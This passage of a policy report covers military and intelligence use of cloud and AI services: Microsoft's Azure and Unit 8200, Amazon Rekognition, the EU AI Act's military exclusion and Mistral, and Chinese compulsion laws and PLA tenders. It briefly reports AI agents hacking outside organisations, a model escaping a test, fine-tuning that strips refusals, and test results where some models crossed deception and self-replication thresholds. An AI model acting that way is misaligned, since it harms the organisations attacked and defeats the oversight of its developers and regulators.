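Microsoft also bid for Nimbus. It lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to Guardian reporting cited in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts reportedly require them to sidestep legal orders*. Microsoft supplied the defence ministry under separate contracts that kept its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

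The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to process intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed the matter and hired an outside firm, but Fortune noted that it did not name the firm. After interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

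On 6 August the Guardian and its partners published the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the system had reportedly run since 2022 in a "customised and segregated area" of the platform. Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

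Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The company had promised customers that it would not look at their content in such an investigation, so the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on 25 September, that these records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

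Cloud companies charge for what customers use, so their records show how much data a customer stores, where it is and which tools the customer runs. 11,500 terabytes would hold about 400 million hours of speech at 64 kilobits per second, the rate of a standard digital phone line. But drone video could fill the same space, and it is unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200. The reporters' sources could describe what the files contained, which Microsoft's billing records did not show. Smith acknowledged that some of those sources "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments.

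Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, reports that the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The company did not say how the ministry responded. Microsoft had a strong circumstantial case, which is a reasonable basis for suspending a service, but it never confirmed what the files contained. The June report does not establish whether anyone used the calls to choose targets.

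The first review may have failed because the employees it relied on were not candid. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, describes staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, who seemed to understand the project's military purpose. Senior executives later had to consider whether these employees had concealed information when questioned.

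Some employees may also have felt unable to speak. In its June report, Microsoft promised a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A clearance can forbid an employee to tell even their employer what a customer is doing. Microsoft did not say that this had happened in Israel, but such a restriction would explain how a company could break its own rules without its headquarters knowing.

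### Where the data went

Microsoft disabled some of the subscriptions used by one unit, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and its June report still lists cloud and AI services, including translation, among what it supplies to the ministry. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups welcomed the cut-off but wanted Microsoft to go further.

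Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's article, and the recordings may already have been gone by then. The Guardian later reported that they appeared to have left the country soon after publication, and its sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move them to Amazon. If the unit did so, Microsoft ended its own involvement but not the surveillance, and the recordings went to a supplier that had reportedly given up the right to cut Israel off.

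In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli army department known as Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in early 2024, to analyse them with the company's facial-recognition tool, Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* says the military reportedly used the tool to look for hostages as well as suspected militants. The leaked documents do not show how accurate a match had to be, whether people checked the results, or whether Rekognition led to any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

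Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. But the department had reportedly notified Amazon of the upload, so someone at the company may have known about the project without being able to see the photographs. Amazon also has billing records, as Microsoft did. But under the reported Nimbus terms, it has little reason to check those records for breaches, because it could not suspend the service if it found one. The digital-rights group EFF says Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information.

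Microsoft's relations with Israel worsened in 2026. Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, left in May after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. In its announcement, Microsoft praised the subsidiary's growth and said only that he was "stepping down". The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former employees, accused the company of trying to conceal its actions. Microsoft's June report does not mention Haimovich's departure.

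The ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Defence units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to The Jerusalem Post. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described the company's local image as being at a low, partly because of the cut-off. But some of the lost business has little to do with Unit 8200, since civilian ministries were also moving to Amazon and Google, which had won the Nimbus contract in 2021.

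### Journalists and staff as detectors

IHRB attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review rather than to internal criticism or whistleblowing. This understates the role of employees, whose concerns Microsoft had cited as one reason for its first review. Someone with access to the company's internal documents must also have leaked them. In the condition set out earlier, the leaks raised p, the chance that a breach becomes known, from near zero to near certainty.

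Leaks are still an unreliable way to enforce a contract. The system had reportedly run for about three years before the Guardian exposed it. Sources in an intelligence unit risk prosecution, and a leak can reveal legitimate methods to people planning attacks. Publication may have helped Unit 8200 avoid the consequences by giving it seven weeks to move the data. A private tip to Microsoft would have avoided that problem, but the company had already cleared the ministry once and might not have looked again without public pressure.

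Employees who object openly also risk their jobs. Companies have fired some protesters, including Ahmed Shahrour, an Amazon engineer who had emailed executives and urged colleagues to oppose Nimbus (The Seattle Times, 2026). An employer can have good reason to discipline staff who disrupt its offices, but other employees may conclude that any objection is dangerous. Microsoft has since opened an anonymous channel, Trusted Technology Review, for reports that its technology is being misused. The channel could help engineers who notice something odd in a customer's orders, but it is less useful to those whose clearances forbid them to describe what they have seen.

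### Foreign customers and the home government

A company probably takes a smaller risk when it enforces its rules against a foreign government than against its own. Israel could complain and move its business elsewhere, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company's home government can impose a much harsher penalty for keeping a promise.

Microsoft also had a legal reason to act, whatever the customer's nationality. The recordings were on servers in the European Union, where IHRB says the company feared prosecution under strict data-privacy law. Google and Amazon face less of this legal pressure because they agreed to build data centres in Israel for Nimbus, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

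Google's record suggests that a government's nationality matters less than bargaining power. Google reportedly agreed in 2021 that it could not suspend Israel's service, and in 2026 that it could not veto the Pentagon's lawful decisions. Before the Nimbus award, one of its lawyers warned that it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract". Anthropic, by contrast, resisted its own government, although it was refusing to give up a restriction and could not see whether the Pentagon had broken one.

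Microsoft would be the best test of the question because it supplies both armed forces. It filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but that was much less risky than cutting off an American unit would be. Nobody has yet presented it with equally detailed evidence of mass surveillance by the Pentagon. Even if someone did, there might be no breach of contract for Microsoft to act on, because the Pentagon's announced standard of "lawful operational use" may permit surveillance that Microsoft's ordinary terms forbid.

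## France, Mistral and the military exclusion in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires much of what AI developers promise voluntarily in their safety frameworks, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. However, the Act does not apply to military use, and Europe's leading model developer, the Paris company Mistral AI, supplies the French armed forces.

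### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording, which a July 2026 reform left unchanged. The exclusion applies equally to private contractors and armies.

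The phrase "in so far" applies the exclusion to particular uses of a system, so the same product can be covered by the Act for some customers and not for others. Read alone, "exclusively" might seem to exclude only systems that have no civilian use. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's preamble, covers the main cases. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but create no duties themselves.

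| Case | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armed forces | No | Nobody |
| It sells the system to armed forces and hospitals | Yes, except to the forces' own military use | The company |
| An army adopts a civilian system, with or without changes | Not to the army's use | The company, for its civilian product |
| Police or aid workers use a military system, even temporarily | Yes, for that use | Whoever puts it to the new use, unless it already complies |

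The last case is a practical problem in France, where the gendarmerie is part of the armed forces but does ordinary police work. The Act would apply to an intelligence tool if gendarmes used it to find burglars, but not if they used it to look for foreign spies. Many cases are less clear, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act covers. An agency that calls a violent protest a threat to national security exempts its own software from the Act, and outsiders may never learn that it did.

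### Duties on models and duties on systems

The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, separately from the systems that companies build with it. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while two nearby exemptions for research mention "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the drafters left models out of the military exclusion deliberately. A developer that sells a model commercially in Europe therefore keeps its duties for that model, even if an army is also a customer.

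It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model built for one ministry. Selling it to the ministry looks like placing it on the market, which would make them apply. But Article 2(3) also states that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and the ministry could argue that giving EU regulators a technical file would affect those powers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

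Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to have. These developers must run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include cyber-attacks, manipulation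 of people, AI that escapes human control, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter asks them to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office sees much more than the public.

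Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they meet the legal duties by other means. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

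### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million. The office can also order a developer to take a model off the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage", 2026).

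The July reform, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not delay these powers, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If French soldiers passed a targeting tool to the police next year, the Act would cover the new use, but most of the detailed requirements would not yet apply. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

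The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing "in real world conditions", and an accidental escape does not clearly fall into either category.

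The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, 高 reports. A regulator that relies on a company blog post to learn of a public incident is unlikely to discover a classified one.

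### Mistral's military work

Mistral has worked with the French armed forces ministry since at least March 2025, when it signed a first agreement with AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency. The ministry announced that agreement alongside a programme to develop autonomous robots that operate in packs. In December 2025 the ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

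Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that Mistral's models and software are available to all the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's military division designs France's nuclear warheads, but access to the models does not mean that the division uses them for that work.

AMIAD's uses for Mistral's technology include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and helping to run Pendragon, a robotic army unit, according to an interview with the agency's deputy technical director, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* ("A real paradigm shift") (Thierry, 2026). Mistral is also part of Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme that includes the defence companies Thales and Safran.

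In February 2025, Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes attack drones and battlefield software. The two companies planned to build models that take in images and written instructions and choose actions for a machine to carry out. A drone that used such a model only for war would fall outside the EU AI Act, but Mistral would still have to meet the Act's usual obligations for any general-purpose model it also sold commercially.

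Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, automation and embedded systems (software that runs inside equipment). It also mentions turning "key products" for French defence into finished goods, but does not name them. Readers cannot tell whether a Mistral model will help choose targets, or what would happen if the company objected.

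Mistral has released several models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including armies, download, change and use them for any purpose. A later restriction on military use would therefore affect only Mistral's other products and future releases.

### A safety file and a ministry's servers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, signs the Code and sells the model across Europe. The model is over the systemic-risk threshold, so the developer prepares a full safety file. A defence ministry then buys a copy, installs it on its own servers and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on classified intelligence reports. This takes 3 × 10^23 operations, 1 percent of the original amount.

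| Document | Who may see it | Does it cover the ministry's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | No |
| Guide for companies building on the model | Those companies, and the ministry if its contract provides for it | Only what the ministry left unchanged |
| Summary of training data | Anyone | Not the classified data |
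| Safety report under the Code | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No |
| Serious incident reports | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Unlikely, because the ministry need not tell the developer |
| Tests of the fine-tuned model | Whoever the ministry chooses | Yes, if the ministry runs any |

All of the developer's duties continue after it delivers the model. It must update the file and report serious incidents, but the file describes the model before fine-tuning, which the ministry no longer uses. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals even when nobody intends it to, so the original safety tests may be poor evidence of how the new version behaves.

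The Act probably doesn't require a second file. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power, here 10^25 operations. The ministry used far less. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that compute is only a rule of thumb and the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. A small amount of training that removed a model's refusals might meet that test. But the ministry would not be placing its version on the market, and could also invoke national security.

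If the developer later finds that the original model gives dangerous help with cyber-attacks, it must reduce the risk, and the AI Office could order it to withdraw the commercial version. But the ministry could keep using its copy. An engineer at the developer could report a false safety file through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but a complaint about how the ministry used the model would fall outside the Act and might disclose a state secret.

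### Should the Act cover military use?

The first legal argument for the exclusion is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. Governments never gave the EU authority over their armies, and many voters would not want them to. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. The civil-society group ECNL (2022) traced this reasoning to an early compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the EU Council.

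International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires France to check that any new weapon is lawful. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, because a file describing a military model's weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy, and every additional office that holds a copy is another place to steal it from.

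These are good reasons to keep military files from EU regulators, but they do not show that anyone else is doing the AI Office's work. Humanitarian law covers how armies fight, not which tests a developer must run, and the legal review of new weapons may not cover a language model that only helps to plan a mission. France also does not have to publish the results of its reviews. Humanitarian law barely applies to peacetime surveillance, which leaves national law and human rights treaties. The exclusion can therefore remove outside scrutiny of a model used where an error could kill people, even though the same model still has a safety file when it is used in a customer-service chatbot.

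According to the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD's director reports to the minister through a committee that the minister chairs. The defence ethics committee concluded in 2021 that France should not use fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it only advises the minister. The ministry decides whether a model is safe enough while also wanting it to perform well.

Verfassungsblog argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to retain or hand over data, even for national security. Article 2(3), by contrast, exempts private companies as well as the state. The rulings might help a developer that a government had compelled to supply a model, but they are less relevant to Mistral, which chose to sign a contract.

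California's SB 53 has a similar gap for lawful federal activity, so Europe is not alone in leaving out the armed forces. France could reduce the problem without involving the EU. For example, a security-cleared body outside the ministry could repeat the original safety tests on each fine-tuned model and publish only the fact that it had done so.

### Independence from foreign suppliers

France works closely with Mistral mainly to secure its independence. The company promises to ensure France's "technological independence", and the Ministère des Armées' recruitment notice *Acheteur marchés publics F/H* describes AMIAD's work as strengthening the country's technological sovereignty. The Pentagon can choose among American suppliers, so its dispute with Anthropic was about whether a domestic company could limit lawful uses. French officials have to worry that a foreign company or its government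 might cut them off. The US government's order to stop using Claude showed how quickly politics can end a military's access to a model, although in that case the government cut off its own forces.

An army that keeps a model on its own servers is protected from this, but the developer cannot see how the army uses the model. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Gov. France and the Pentagon want this control for different reasons, but the effect on any usage restriction is the same.

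Mistral should have some bargaining power, because France has no other domestic developer of comparable standing. But the state investment bank Bpifrance owns part of the company, French law allows the government to requisition goods and services for national defence, and much of Mistral's appeal to public customers comes from being a dependable French supplier. A public refusal like Anthropic's would damage that appeal, so keeping a promise the government disliked could seriously harm the company even if no minister threatened it.

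The ministry is also trying to avoid depending on any one supplier. France's arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can integrate AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). If the new clauses work, the ministry could replace a developer that objected to a particular use of its AI.

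Other European governments may not regard a French supplier as their own. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that Arcadia failed to win EU funding because it was considered too French, even though its shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries. A Polish or Estonian officer who relied on Mistral would still depend on a company that answers to a foreign government, and the AI Act would give the officer's own government no right to see how France had tested the military version of Mistral's models.

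## China: legal duties to the state and developers' safety promises

Foreign governments have more reason to doubt a Chinese developer than a French one, because Chinese law requires organisations to help the state's intelligence agencies. Chinese developers have still made safety promises that resemble American ones. Many of these developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test a model without trusting the company.

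### Military-civil fusion in plan and in practice

Military-civil fusion is China's state policy of making civilian technology, firms and researchers available to its armed forces, and the reverse. It grew out of Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy of encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present version in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy, and in 2017 he created and chaired a central commission to run it. The policy aims to move civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and to make the state-owned arms makers compete with civilian firms.

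McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describe the procurement reforms as a mixed success. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Of these, 243, or 72 percent, were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions, but their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. Where the notices gave a price, these companies received about a quarter of the money awarded to the 338 organisations.

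These figures are weak evidence of how many frontier developers work for the PLA. "AI-related" includes virtual reality, logistics and robots, so a firm that sold a drone simulator counts the same as one that sold a language model. The data exclude classified contracts, and the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions of their ownership. They also caution that it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the private firms' success.

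The leading private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It has close ties to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped the Chinese government monitor people in Xinjiang and Tibet.

Companies have commercial reasons to bid. McFaul and colleagues note that a small public contract can lead to more profitable private ones, and that registered military suppliers receive subsidies. 100 Trust, a private company that had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek's models, received a one-year ban from military procurement for submitting falsified bidding documents. If the PLA could direct every private firm, it would have little need for tenders or for penalties like this one.

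### Articles 7 and 14

People who argue that a Chinese company cannot refuse the state usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen, "according to law", to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that organisations and citizens "provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". The translations are from *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017).

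On the strictest reading of the law, no Chinese firm may refuse to help with intelligence work. An essay in The Cipher Brief argued that the law's purpose was to tell Chinese people that they "had no choice but to become intelligence collectors". Tanner was more measured but found much to support this view. The law contains no explicit right to refuse and no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work without distinguishing obstruction from failure to help. It also leaves "intelligence" undefined and ties intelligence work to Xi's concept of national security, which covers almost any subject.

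Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, disagreed in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, and its phrase "according to law" may bring in limits from other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. Daum thought Article 11 best indicated what intelligence work means. According to China Justice Observer's summary, that work concerns harmful acts by foreign organisations or individuals, or by people they direct, fund or collude with.

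If Daum is right, an intelligence agency could fairly easily demand a suspected foreign spy's chatbot conversations, but would have a weaker legal basis for ordering the developer to train a model for hacking. Tanner also found a small sign of restraint in the drafting, because the final text dropped "enterprises" from an earlier version's list of those who must assist. Companies are presumably still covered as "organizations".

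Daum's reading of the text is better, but he accepted that a company would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means. A developer needs the government's permission to offer a chatbot to the public, and may depend on state investors or subsidised computing power. Officials can therefore punish a refusal without citing the intelligence law.

Chinese companies do sometimes resist. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. But they were protecting a valuable commercial asset, and the request did not come from an intelligence agency. Relying on a company to refuse would still be unwise, because nobody outside would see whether it had.

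### Data, secrets and software flaws

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives officials a clearer way to obtain a chatbot's records. Police and state security agencies that need data for a criminal or national-security investigation must first get approval, and the organisation holding the data must then cooperate. Refusal carries a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A large developer could easily afford that, so the fine is probably only a small part of the consequences of refusing. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission.

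Other rules limit what a developer can tell the public. China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024 and kept a broad definition of state secrets, according to Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*. Ross also notes that people with access to classified information need approval to travel abroad, and that this restriction can continue after they leave their jobs. A safety researcher who had tested a military model might therefore be unable to attend a foreign conference, even to discuss unrelated work.

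The revision also covers "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but might cause harm if leaked. NKK (2025), a Swedish centre for research on China, thinks the category adds to the uncertainty. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* defends it by comparing it to America's "Controlled Unclassified Information", which officials also keep from the public. The comparison is reasonable, but a developer that cannot tell what the category covers will probably publish less than the law allows.

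Since 2021 China has also regulated how people disclose software flaws. A company must report flaws in its own products to the industry ministry within two days. Someone who finds an unpublished flaw in another company's product may tell that company, even if it is foreign, but may not tell any other foreign organisation. If a Chinese developer built a model as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, the developer could warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but could not show the evidence to a foreign evaluator. Foreigners would also worry that Chinese hackers might learn of flaws before anyone repaired them, much as critics worry that the NSA might.

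### The revised mobilisation law

A revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on 1 October 2026. 党建网, a website run by the Communist Party's propaganda department, published the full text as *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) ("The National Defense Mobilization Law takes effect on 1 October 2026"). Companies with military production or maintenance tasks must stockpile the technology, data and software they need. Once the state orders mobilisation, companies that supply them with technology, data or software must put military needs first.

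The legislature's standing committee decides whether to mobilise when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. If the threat is direct and urgent, the government and the military leadership can act at once and report to the committee. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American think tank, believes China could use these powers short of war, including to mobilise its civilian AI sector. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) ("Amendment of China's Defence Mobilisation Law"), by the Polish government think tank OSW, finds that China can now mobilise technological and digital resources quickly to a much greater extent, though the system has not fundamentally changed.

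In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman used Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, to argue that Chinese law treats such a model as "a mobilizable asset" whatever its origins. This fairly describes what could happen after a mobilisation order, but it goes further than the draft law's text does for peacetime. The stockpiling duty applies to companies that already have a military task, and Hoffman does not identify one for Moonshot. All organisations have a general duty to complete mobilisation preparations "in accordance with law" in peacetime, but the law does not specify what that would mean for an AI developer.

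The PLA could copy a model's weights without depriving the developer of them, whereas requisitioning a ship visibly takes it from its owner. The developer could go on serving its civilian customers, who would notice nothing.

### Compulsion in the United States and China

American law also contains powers to compel companies, and some of them look similar on paper.

| Question | United States | China |
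|---|---|---|
| Can the state put military orders first? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | Yes, after a mobilisation order |
| Can it demand data in secret? | Yes, through FISA orders and national security letters | Yes, under the intelligence and data-security laws |
| Can a company challenge a demand in court? | Yes, and companies have done so | The intelligence law provides no clear way |
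| Has an AI developer openly refused the armed forces? | Anthropic did in 2026 | There is no known case |

The differences are greatest after a company refuses. Anthropic could explain its refusal in public and challenge the penalties in court, and it is still developing and selling models. Tanner noted in 2017 that American companies had often gone to court over intelligence requests and the gag orders that came with them.

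None of this guarantees that an American company will keep its limits. Google and OpenAI accepted lawful-use terms without being compelled, and a secret order can bind an American company for years. But courts and the press give outsiders a reasonable chance of learning about a conflict, and a company that refuses has some prospect of surviving. These factors raise p and somewhat limit S in the condition given at the start of this report.

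The lack of a public refusal by a Chinese developer is hard to interpret. The PLA may never have asked for something a developer wanted to withhold, or a developer may have refused in private and got its way. Either way, no Chinese developer has had a chance to show its sincerity by resisting in public, as Anthropic did, so foreigners have no comparable episode by which to judge one.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM in military tenders

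There is good evidence that the PLA wants to use the leading Chinese models. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 km/h. It runs on DeepSeek's technology, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). Taiwan News, citing Reuters, reported about a dozen tenders that year in which PLA-linked organisations mentioned DeepSeek. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that one PLA document requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

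A joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives added newer records in November 2026. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes three of them:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.
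- On 10 July 2026 a notice for a cyber training range specified DeepSeek, and called for the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, but suppliers often deliver less than a tender specifies. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, report that PLA experts want to connect DeepSeek to the whole chain of command, from intelligence collection to control of forces.

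A tender that names a model also does not show that the model's developer took part. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can install the model on military servers without asking or telling the company. DeepSeek may well know no more about some of these projects than Anthropic knows about Claude Gov. DroneXL (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Norinco and the defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about military use, and that Alibaba declined to comment.

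The evidence of direct contact is stronger for Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They concluded from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a channel to Zhipu, but they did not report what the two sides discussed. Both committees' chairmen are Republicans who want American companies to build a rival to China's open models, so they have an interest in presenting Zhipu as a threat, but the committees' caution about the visits makes the finding more believable.

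The US government had already acted against several of these companies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu by adding it to the Entity List, for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The same month, the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military to target the United States. Alibaba called the allegation completely false.

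Listings and denials are both weak evidence. The government doesn't have to publish the intelligence behind a listing, and a company that did work secretly for the PLA would be obliged to deny it. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and other companies' products built using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). An agency that uses DeepSeek's online service sends its data to China, where the Data Security Law applies. If it instead runs the downloaded model on its own machines, its data can stay there, and the remaining worry is how the model behaves.

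### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the original signatories at Seoul. By signing, it committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it missed that deadline.

More Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments, published in December 2024 by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the industry ministry. The seventeen signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. Much of this resembles what American companies promised the White House in 2023. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese commitments do not include setting danger thresholds or halting, and they place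 no limits on military customers.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers misuse, accidents and loss of human control, and uses two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a "red line" marks a danger that should stop development or release. The framework resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks more closely than the alliance's commitments do, but it is a proposal and does not bind companies that have not adopted it.

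The laboratory also published the results of testing Chinese and foreign models against the thresholds in seven areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

| Area | Result in the July 2025 tests |
|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, and AI research outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication and deception | Most stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
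| Persuasion and manipulation | Most crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it |
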